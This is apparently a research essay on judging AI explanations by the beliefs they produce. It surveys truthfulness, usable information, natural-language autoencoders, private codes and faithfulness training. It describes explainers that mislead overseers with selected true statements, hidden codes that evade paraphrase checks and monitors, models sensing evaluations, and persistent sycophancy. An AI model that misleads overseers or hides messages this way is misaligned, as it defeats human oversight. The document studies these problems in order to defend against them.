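We could judge an explanation by what it asserts instead of by its effect on the reader. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose this for AI systems in general. They would like systems to be *broadly truthful*, which includes being clear, admitting the limits of their knowledge and not misleading people with true statements. But they consider this too vague to enforce, so they recommend starting with *narrow truthfulness*, which just means not stating falsehoods.

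More precisely, they want AI systems to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system should have been able to recognise as such. It doesn't matter why the system made the statement or how any listener reacts, and a system is nearly always allowed to stay silent. Evans and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects because tracing the harm from a statement is difficult and expensive, and people who have been deceived may never find out.

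They also prefer truthfulness to honesty, which would require a system to say only what it believes. It is difficult to establish what a system believes, and an honesty rule could also encourage false beliefs. If training rewards both honesty and stating a useful falsehood, a system gets the most reward by believing the falsehood it states.

Narrow truthfulness would stop the persuasive explainer from calling unsafe models "safe", at least if someone could catch it. But the explainer could get the same result without saying anything false. Suppose every safe model and 3/7 of unsafe models pass a certain test. The explainer truthfully reports whether each model passed. The reader hears that 60 models passed, gives each a 50% chance of being safe, and approves all of them. Everything in the table stays the same, and the explainer manipulates the reader only through its choice of test.

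Allowing an explainer to leave facts out creates a similar gap. The explanation that left out age misled the doctor, even though it may have contained no false statement about the model.

A rule against false statements also does not change the explainer's incentives. If training still rewards approval, it will favour whatever persuasive methods the rule permits. The rule could even do harm if readers trust an explainer more because it never says anything false, since true statements could then mislead them more easily. Whether this harm would outweigh the benefit of fewer falsehoods is an empirical question, and probably depends on how skilled the explainer is.

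Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call *truthfulness amplification*. The reader asks follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would consider the last statement misleading. An explainer that had picked a weak test would then have to admit it or lie. This is an advantage of conversation over a fixed text. But the reader has to think to ask, and this works only if someone can tell whether the answer is true. An answer about why a model chose its words concerns the model's internal state, which brings back the problem of the diamond.

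A standard for assertions can catch errors that the belief standard misses. Claude's false account of how it adds 36 and 59 would pass a belief test that used only easy sums, but it would fail a check against the model's internal activity. Narrow truthfulness therefore looks like a sensible minimum for explanations, with belief tests added to catch misleading selections of true statements.

### Correct beliefs that bypass the reader's judgement

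Suppose a model ignores patients' age, and its explainer is rewarded if the doctor believes this. The explainer has learned that she tends to believe whatever comes with a moving story about a patient. So it describes a young woman whose heart attack went unnoticed, and the doctor is convinced that the model ignores age. Her belief is correct, but the same story would have convinced her just as well if the model had relied heavily on age.

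Taken on its own, this explanation meets the belief standard. The obvious objection is that the doctor's belief didn't depend on any evidence about the model. Evans and colleagues use a similar idea to define an AI's lie more precisely, as a false statement that would have changed with the speaker's interests across many slightly different situations, but hardly at all with the facts. We can also ask whether a true statement that happens to suit the speaker would have changed with the speaker's interests or with the facts.

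Testing the explainer on many models would catch most cases. An explainer that tells the moving story whenever that wins approval will also tell it about models that do rely on age, giving the doctor false beliefs about them. The belief standard works better for testing how an explainer generally behaves than for judging a single explanation.

The remaining case is an explainer that manipulates readers only into believing the truth. Its readers would score perfectly, which is enough for someone who cares only about their accuracy. But an overseer also reads explanations to find out when something has gone wrong, and if the explainer becomes mistaken or its aims change, she will go on believing whatever it leads her to believe. Her correct beliefs are worth having, but they shouldn't count as evidence that she can oversee the model.

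Testers could check whether readers can tell true explanations from false ones by sometimes giving them a false explanation in the same style. If readers accept it as readily as the true ones, their accuracy depends entirely on whether the explainer tells them the truth. The experiments in which people accepted wrong answers after reading persuasive arguments suggest that many readers would accept the false explanations.

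### Possible safeguards

Testers could *compare the explanation with full disclosure* by measuring how much of the possible improvement the reader got. The persuasive explainer delivers 29% of that improvement by the Brier score and none by the number of correct decisions, which looks much less impressive than "beliefs improved". NSG already works this way, dividing the gain by the largest possible gain.

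However, a low score could mean that the explainer is holding something back, that it doesn't know the answer, or that the reader didn't understand. Even the best models in Mayne and colleagues' experiments fell far short of the maximum, but that doesn't prove they were concealing the rest. The direction of the remaining errors is more informative. The persuasive explainer's reader never rejects a safe model, and all 30 of her mistakes earn the explainer a reward. If the explainer were merely incompetent, she would probably reject some safe models too.

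Full disclosure is also hard to define, since giving the reader the model's weights wouldn't help them. The fair comparison is with the most informative explanation this reader could absorb, but to write it, the tester would have to know what the explainer knows.

Another safeguard is to ask questions that the explainer can't predict. An explainer that has the questions in advance can prepare the reader for those and neglect or distort the rest. If the tester picks a few questions at random from a very large set, the explainer does best by preparing the reader for all of them. The set can include questions that take a lot of work to check. If the tester thoroughly investigates 5% of these and the explainer can't predict which, it has an incentive to inform the reader about the other 95% as well.

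This makes many more questions checkable, perhaps enough to cover most beliefs about behaviour, but it can't help with questions that nobody could ever check. Astral Codex Ten describes a version of this idea for the diamond. A skilled operator stages thefts that fool everyone watching the camera, but she knows where the diamond is, so she can mark the reporter's answers correctly. This penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but one that simulates the operator would still pass, and would fail only when a theft fooled her too.

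Some entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prize tried to reward honest reporters indirectly. One proposal favoured reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could vary its answers at random among the possibilities that fit the video. Another proposal rewarded answers that help a second AI, but this might lead the two AIs to develop a private code.

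Lang and Forré propose a third safeguard, an *explicit model of what the evaluator believes*. In their theory, a person judges an AI's behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Her feedback is a sum over these features:

feedback = Σ (how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

The behaviour's real value to her is the same sum, with each feature's actual strength in place of the strength she believed it had. If the trainer knows that she believed the hand had grasped the ball, he can credit her praise to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the ball. Future training will then reward real grasps, even though her feedback was mistaken.

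The evaluator's feedback can be ambiguous. If she believes the ball was lifted in every video where she believes it was grasped, the trainer can learn only the total value of grasping and lifting from her feedback. To separate the two values, the trainer needs a video where she believes one happened without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the videos linearly span every combination of features that can really occur. Nobody can list all of a person's concepts, but they also show that a broader model can sometimes replace an exact one, and they suggest building it from a large pretrained AI model. The work is theoretical, so it is unknown how well this would work in practice.

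A model of the reader's beliefs could help when explanations are rewarded for approval. If the doctor praises an explanation because she believes it lists every factor that mattered, the trainer can learn that she values completeness and avoid rewarding explanations that only seem complete. But he still has to find out which explanations are complete, and he can't learn that from her feedback. An accurate model of what she will believe is also what a persuasive explainer needs most, so a developer who builds one has good reason to keep it out of the explainer's training.

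## If the reader decides what an explanation means, which reader should decide?

If anyone could serve as the reader, explanations that no person could use would meet the belief standard. Suppose the heart disease model gave the doctor a printout of all its activations. For a reader of unlimited ability, this would be a perfect explanation, because she could work out everything the numbers encode. She could do the same if the model first encrypted the numbers with a reversible cipher.

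*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In classical information theory, these messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a real eavesdropper with limited computing power may learn nothing from them.

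If the unlimited reader also had the model's weights, she could work through its calculations herself, so no explanation would improve her predictions. With or without the weights, we can't tell from her beliefs whether an explanation would help the doctor.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a class of limited ones. They define a class by the prediction rules that its members are able to use. Each rule turns a text into a probability for every possible answer, and it incurs a penalty of −log₂(p), where p is the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be right. The *usable information* in a text is the amount by which the text lowers the average penalty of the best rule in the class:

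usable information = lowest average penalty without the text − lowest average penalty with the text

If the class contains every possible rule, this equals the classical measure. For a limited class it can be much smaller.

In an example with invented numbers, the heart disease model is equally likely to answer yes or no for the next patient. One explainer predicts the answer in a plain sentence and is right 90% of the time. A second explainer mentions two symptoms that have nothing to do with the answer. It writes "chest pain and dizziness" if the answer will be yes and "dizziness and chest pain" if it will be no, and the order is always right.

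Without any text, the best rule assigns each answer a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. With the plain sentence, the best rule assigns the predicted answer a probability of 90%, lowering the average penalty to 0.47 bits. The table shows the usable information in each sentence.

| Sentence | Readers who ignore word order | Readers who check word order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
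| Coded, always right | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Readers who check the order should prefer the coded sentence, and everyone else should prefer the plain one. If a colleague who knows the code rewrites the coded sentence as "the answer will be yes", the new sentence is worth 1 bit to everybody. Xu and colleagues show that processing a text can add usable information by doing work that the reader couldn't do, whereas in classical information theory processing can never add information.

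Their measure can't detect when an explanation makes readers' beliefs worse. It uses only the best rule in the class, and every class includes the option of ignoring the text, so usable information is never negative. Real readers don't always ignore the text. Some might see "chest pain" in the coded sentence, confidently predict yes every time, and be wrong about half the patients. The usable information would still be zero. A belief test therefore has to score the predictions readers actually make.

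The difference between the two columns can be used to detect *steganography*, the hiding of a message in innocent-looking text. Older methods require a known standard of what innocent text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a generalised version of usable information to compare how much the text helps agents who can decode it with how much it helps agents who can't. In the example, the gap is 1 bit for the coded sentence and zero for the plain one.

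### A reader as the training signal

In the natural-language autoencoders described earlier, the *verbalizer* writes a description of an activation. The *reconstructor* serves as the reader throughout training and tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This standard judges an explanation by the "belief" it produces in the reconstructor, which is a list of numbers that researchers can compare exactly with the original activation.

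Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖ is the distance between them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

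variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm-up stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to relate to what the activation encodes. Any text can score well if the reconstructor can decode it. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became gibberish while the score went up.

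Two measures keep the text in English. The first is the warm-up, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learns to produce these descriptions from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The second is a penalty, during the main training, for drifting too far from how the verbalizer wrote after the warm-up. The text stayed readable, although the writing got steadily worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce a hidden code.

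The warm-up also means that the descriptions begin as Claude's guesses. Other researchers have tested how much this matters, using a small autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B. They first made each of Claude's descriptions end with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed this sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information.

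Then they told Claude to write false descriptions. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% after a normal warm-up, but a separate model judged only 0.7% of its claims to be accurate. Even with the normal warm-up, accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. The false descriptions did usually quote the last word of the snippet correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each description explained 67% of the variance. The reconstructor can apparently succeed even when most of the description is false.

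### What the descriptions get wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many invented details in the text from their much larger system. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer produced the false claim that the passage cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions in the text were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check any single claim.

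They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on particular wording or order, these changes should have lowered its score sharply, but the score dropped only slightly.

To check further whether the descriptions detect Claude's suspicion of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered Claude's internal state directly. When they added a pattern of activity associated with being tested, the descriptions mentioned testing more often on all six benchmarks they tried. Subtracting the pattern made these mentions rarer.

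The researchers looked at 50 positions in each response and counted the response as suspicious if the description of any of them mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were suspicious by this measure, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote down any suspicion. But the researchers warn that the percentages aren't calibrated. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Claude's own writing did. A reader who uses the descriptions to compare two tests might well reach the right conclusion, but one who takes a low percentage as proof that Claude suspected nothing could be badly wrong.

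### Flipping one claim at a time

A good reconstruction can't show which parts of a description the reconstructor used. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests this one claim at a time:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds it from the description.
2. Another model changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone.
3. The reconstructor tries again with the altered description.
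4. If its score falls by more than a set amount, the claim is *grounded*, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it.

The edits have to be precise. One editing model often also rewrote the surrounding text, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. Dingeto therefore used a different editor, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded. That figure ranged from 1.6% to 4.2% depending on how large a drop in the score counted as grounding. Paraphrasing the whole description lowered the score only to 0.75, while blanking out its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor evidently used the description's general meaning and hardly any of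 its details.

The true share of grounded claims is probably higher than 2%, because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a similar method detected that topic only 28% of the time. The activations may also have contained few specific facts for the descriptions to report. When Dingeto tried to read such facts directly from the activations, accuracy was only about a third of that for the general topic. The verbalizer seems to have filled gaps with plausible details rather than withholding information.

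Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result with a released autoencoder built on the same model. The reconstructor had to choose between the correct description of an activation and an alternative. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described another conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the correct description with one claim falsified, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The second result could be chance, since it comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï argues that this result is expected because the training never requires a description to rule anything out.

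However, Denamganaï had to assume that the original description was true. If the verbalizer's original mention of the trademark was false, both versions were false and the comparison had no right answer. The low score may therefore reflect false details in the verbalizer's descriptions as well as the reconstructor's insensitivity to detail.

### Private codes

To test whether false claims could carry information, Dingeto needed activations whose content he knew exactly, so he trained small models on invented stories that all followed a template. Each story had five facts: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The autoencoder read an activation taken after the first three facts had appeared but before the last two.

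In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer described "a story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", who later paints and finds a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94. The table shows what happened when Dingeto flipped each claim. He counted a claim as grounded if flipping it lowered the score by more than 0.05.

| Claim | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
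|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No, forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No, compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | No, juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | No, bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false claims and barely used the true one. "Market", "mirror" and "paint" had become a private code that carried information to the reconstructor but misled anyone who took the words at their ordinary meaning. Such codes formed in all five runs of the standard training, with two different kinds of story. The models had learned together, and any convention they shared was good enough, so the codes formed without any reward for secrecy.

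Dingeto exposed the codes by using a second reconstructor, which had learned to read descriptions without seeing this verbalizer's output. For the facts that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The true claims that had affected the first reconstructor's output still affected the second's. If the second were just a worse reader, those claims should have lost their effect too.

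Paraphrase tests can miss these codes. "Mia is at the market" means the same as "Mia is visiting a market", so a code that uses "market" to stand for something else could survive paraphrasing, and even translation into French. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions and found that this did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of another conversation. Like the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this is good evidence against codes in the wording but weaker evidence against codes in the content. Dingeto found that few specific claims in the released system's descriptions are grounded, which leaves less room for content codes there but doesn't rule them out, because the test can miss a lot. A more direct check would be to have an independently trained reconstructor read those descriptions.

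The evidence that private codes form comes from one author and mostly from tiny models trained on artificial stories. The set-up may also have encouraged the codes. The warm-up taught the verbalizer to state all five facts, including two that the model hadn't read yet. The verbalizer couldn't know those two, so the words it used for them could carry other information, as "paint" did. A verbalizer for ordinary text doesn't have to state a fixed set of facts, although it does invent details. Ordinary training can evidently produce private codes, but nobody has shown that the autoencoders in use contain them.

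Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study instead of its readers. During the model's training, developers add simple predictors to recover chosen facts, such as the place in the story, from its activations. The model learns to keep those facts in an easily read form. New autoencoders trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs.

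The remedy worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, but reconstructions still depended on many false words. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. More fundamentally, developers have to choose the facts in advance and know the right answers. They can do this for the words in a passage, but not for whether the model suspects it is being tested.

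### The candidate readers

| Reader | Protects against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the explainer | Text that leaves out too much | Private codes and false claims it doesn't use |
| Trained independently | Codes shared by one pair | Habits and errors common to similar models |
| Varied pool | The quirks of any one reader | Errors that all of them make |
| Ordinary person | Text that only machines or specialists can use | Plausible falsehoods |
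| Expert | Failures due only to a novice's misreading | False beliefs that less careful readers form |
| Idealised reasoner | Failures due to any reader's carelessness | What real readers believe |

A *reader trained with the explainer* takes few resources and needs no labels. If even this reader can't rebuild the activation from the text, the text probably lacks something, but a successful reconstruction is much less informative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked how useful the descriptions were for several purposes over 500 steps of training. The descriptions became more useful for all of these purposes during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written or how a model had solved a maths problem.

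An *independent reader* is the best protection against private codes, but some readers are more independent than others. The model that rewrote the descriptions for Denamganaï belonged to the same Qwen family as the verbalizer, so it might have preserved a habit shared by the whole family. An independent model can also judge truth. Bazzani and Mossing used one to reward true claims and penalise false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, though, the text became vague and hedged. Vague statements are rarely false, so a judge of truth also has to reward informative text. Bazzani and Mossing avoided the problem by using the judge only for the last 50 steps.

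Readers also differ in how much they could have worked out without the explanation. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author. Qwen usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone, so the descriptions had less room to improve its answers. Explanations in other experiments also helped stronger readers less.

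A *varied pool* should therefore include weak and strong readers from different developers, and testers should report more than the average. Suppose one explanation raises each of five readers' accuracy by 10 points, while another raises one reader's accuracy by 50 points and doesn't help the rest. Both average 10 points, but the second may be in a code that only one reader understands. Reporting the smallest gain would distinguish the two, but a good explanation would then score badly if one very weak reader couldn't use it. The full spread of gains is more useful than any single number. Even a varied pool can't correct a mistake that all its members share, and the five readers in Mayne and colleagues' study were sometimes all wrong together.

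An *ordinary person* is the obvious choice for explanations addressed to the public. She doesn't know the code, so "market" gives her a false belief and the description fails, as it should. But fluent text about things she can't check easily misleads her, and testing enough people is expensive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that a regulator who has heard that these descriptions reveal a model's true thoughts may treat them as testimony. He might also take the absence of a suspicious remark as proof of innocence.

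An *expert* does not take each sentence literally. Anthropic's researchers look for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods. Read this way, unreliable text can still be useful. Anthropic asked an AI auditor to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. The same kind of text had not helped readers predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, but the auditor could question the model and follow up leads, so one good hint among many false claims was enough. An expert's success is not evidence that a patient or a busy doctor would come away with correct beliefs from the same text.

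The reader could be an *idealised reasoner*, which draws every justified conclusion and no others, since an explanation shouldn't fail just because somebody read it carelessly. But we would have to decide what this reasoner knows. If it can study thousands of past descriptions alongside the true stories, it will learn what "market" stands for, and the private code will count as a good explanation again. Limiting its computing power doesn't solve this, since the code isn't hard to learn. We would also have to limit its experience, perhaps to the ordinary meanings of words. Even then, people would disagree about what it should conclude when an explanation leaves out age, and they couldn't run an experiment to find out.

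The reader should probably be the person who will act on the explanation, with the training and instructions they will have in practice. For the heart disease model, that is the doctor. Her beliefs determine what happens to the patient, so a text that informs only a reconstructor explains nothing to her. Other readers are useful as checks, especially on an explainer with an incentive to mislead her. If a co-trained reader learns far more from a text than an independent reader does, the text may contain a code. If experts learn far more than the doctor does, she may need better instructions.

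The doctor's training matters because it can turn a code into a shared language. Medical abbreviations mean nothing to most patients, but doctors learn them from textbooks and can check one another's use of them. If "market" reliably stood for "forest" and the doctor had a dictionary listing that meaning, the word would no longer mislead her. The codes in Dingeto's experiments came with no dictionary, and a reader who didn't already know the true story would have had no reason to look for one.

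## Can models be trained to give explanations that produce correct beliefs?

Training works well for narrow questions, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer. It has improved explanations of ordinary answers much less. When researchers trained models to write open-ended accounts of their own odd behaviour, the accounts helped weak readers but misled strong ones.

Explanations may also become more informative without any special training. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG on checkpoints of Olmo 3, copies of the model saved at different points in its training. NSG stayed flat or fell until post-training, when developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. It then generally rose, although it dropped in one version when that version was trained on example conversations. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 34.3% after a final stage of reinforcement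 learning on problems with checkable answers. That stage rewards right answers, so any benefit to the explanations was a by-product. These results cover only one family of models, and Mayne and colleagues conclude only that faithfulness "may increase" during post-training.

### Rewarding correct predictions

Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training incentive. In the simplest version, a reader, usually another model, is given an explanation and predicts the answer to a counterfactual. Training then makes the explanation more likely if the prediction was correct and less likely if it was wrong. But this version can reward a useless explanation if the reader would have predicted correctly without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that model readers "can bypass explanations".

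*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied this kind of reward to the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. In one version, the prompt contained a planted hint and the counterfactual was the same question without it. In the other, a language model wrote related questions, such as one about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. The researchers kept only questions on which the reader and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the reader couldn't do well just by giving its own answer.

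When the reader predicted wrongly, the model also rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the reader got it right. It then learned to imitate the successful versions and avoid the failed ones. Training weighted each example by whether the reasoning had changed the result compared with a reader who saw only the model's answer. In one comparison, rewriting achieved in two hours what took reinforcement learning alone more than ten.

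One test question came from a woman who had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user and gave reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. It was still sycophantic, but a reader could now predict that it would answer differently if the prompt left out the user's opinion.

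The headline gain with hints was 35 points. The score combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers the reader catches × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

On a set of logic questions, the reader caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

On ordinary questions the gain was only 2 points, and it didn't always come from the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, a reader who saw only the model's answers also improved, which means the answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. A separate test on general-knowledge questions found no improvement.

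The contrast between 35 and 2 is somewhat exaggerated, because the second figure is plain accuracy. If a hint changes 20% of answers and false alarms stay the same, catching 87% of those changes instead of 12% would raise plain accuracy by about 15 points, which is still far more than 2.

A likely reason is that a hint gives the model one thing to look for and report, whereas the reason for an ordinary answer varies. The training didn't even carry over well to hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on those hints, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the hint and ordinary versions.

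### Rewarding disclosure without a reader

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a reward that doesn't require a reader. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. They rewarded the explanation for mentioning the insertion if the decision had changed, or for leaving it out if the decision hadn't.

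In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that he wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to wanting to take credit. An explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". The reward doesn't depend on how the explanation describes the word's effect, so an incorrect description would score as well as a correct one.

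Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between how much an insertion influenced a model and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. For inserted words, training raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For hints, they report 0.66 and 0.61, but they give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The highest correlation in those tests was 0.18, for Llama trained on words and tested on hints.

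The other method taught the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They learned to do this fairly well, but their written explanations still didn't mention the word's influence and often included a claim that it had no effect. A model can apparently learn to detect what affects its answers without learning to include it in its explanations.

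### Predicting an edit and explaining a behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tried a wider range of training material. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the experiments from CHIVE, their pipeline for finding and investigating unexpected behaviour. Claude Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one investigated itself, so it couldn't improve merely by copying a stronger investigator.

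In the first kind of training, each model saw one of its own conversations and answered yes or no to whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. In the second, which used the same investigations, the model wrote a full report on why it had behaved as it did.

The researchers then tested both on planted hints, which neither kind of training had targeted. The first task was to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and the second was to explain the answer. An explanation counted as correct if it cited the hint as a cause if and only if the hint had affected the answer. The table shows averages across two sets of hints, calculated from the error rates in the paper's appendices. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same tasks using only the conversations.

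| Task and model | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, Qwen3-8B | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Yes or no, Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 64% | 72% |
| Open explanation, Qwen3-8B | 52% | 51% | 62% |
| Open explanation, Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 68% | 64% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly every question, and the larger model nearly always answered no. After training, the larger model still answered no too often. When a user's stated opinion had changed its moral judgement, it reported this only 11% of the time.

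Yes-or-no training also carried over to new investigations, including conversations from an automated tool that looks for bad behaviour. Both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on every set, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Training therefore brought the models roughly up to what a capable outsider can work out from the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that a different model learns just as well from the same data.

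The open explanations did worse when readers had to use them. Karvonen and colleagues gave them to five readers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, who predicted the effects of particular edits. Explanations the models gave before training helped none of the readers. Explanations they gave after training helped the weakest readers. The strongest became less accurate because these explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. A strong reader already has a good guess, and a false detail can lead it to abandon that guess.

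The format of the reports may have encouraged such errors. A typical report includes results such as "about 97% of the time", which the investigator obtained by running the model repeatedly. A model that writes a report about a new conversation has learned to include such results, but it has run no experiments to obtain them.

The models learned by imitating reports and weren't rewarded when readers predicted correctly, so these findings don't show that such a reward would fail. A reward based on strong readers' predictions would have discouraged the confident errors, though one based only on weak readers' predictions might have reinforced them.

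### Do trained explanations keep up with the model?

Further training can change a model's behaviour, so its explanations might be accurate only for what it used to do. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to answer questions of the form "if the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The correct answers came from the original model and stayed fixed during training. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its ordinary behaviour, but some of it changed anyway.

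Where the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's explanations usually matched its own current behaviour, even though the training answers in all these cases had contradicted that behaviour. The explanations matched 79% of the time for hints on multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

To test whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself.

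This still doesn't show whether the explanations followed the behaviour or the behaviour drifted towards what the model had learned to write in its explanations. In a further experiment that helps settle this, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented topics, without any explanations. It then explained its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time, while a model without the extra training did no better than chance. Since the model had learned the answers without explanations, its explanations must have followed its behaviour. They also continued to match its behaviour when the researchers mixed in training data that made the model more sycophantic.

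The effect depended on the penalty. Without it, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. When the researchers deliberately made some training answers wrong, the effect persisted only if at least about 70% of the answers matched the model's current behaviour. Yet it also persisted when all the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen on just 53% of examples, although overall accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. These two results are hard to reconcile, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain when the effect occurs. The explanations were also very simple, stating only whether the answer would change and to what.

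### When the behaviour changes instead

Suppose the heart disease model relies on age but its explanations mention only chest pain. If training rewards the model when the doctor correctly predicts its answers, the model could improve its score either by mentioning age or by no longer using it. Either change would let the doctor predict the answers correctly, but the second would change the diagnoses and leave the explanations the same.

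Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) separated the two routes in *Self-CTRL*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write rules for how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those that encourage discrimination, and then respond to actual requests. A panel of model judges rewarded agreement between the rules and the responses. One version of the training changed mainly the rules, another mainly the responses, and a third both.

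Changing the rules raised NSG from −9% to 81%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader. Changing the responses cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but NSG fell to −29%. Changing both gave an NSG of 66% and a success rate of 3.5% for harmful requests.

The fall to −29% is surprising because the judges found that the responses now fitted the rules better. Pres and colleagues suggest, in discussing a related test, that the untrained rules remained vague, so different models disagreed about which requests the rules covered. Behaviour can fit an explanation as one reader understands it and still differ from what another reader would predict from the same explanation.

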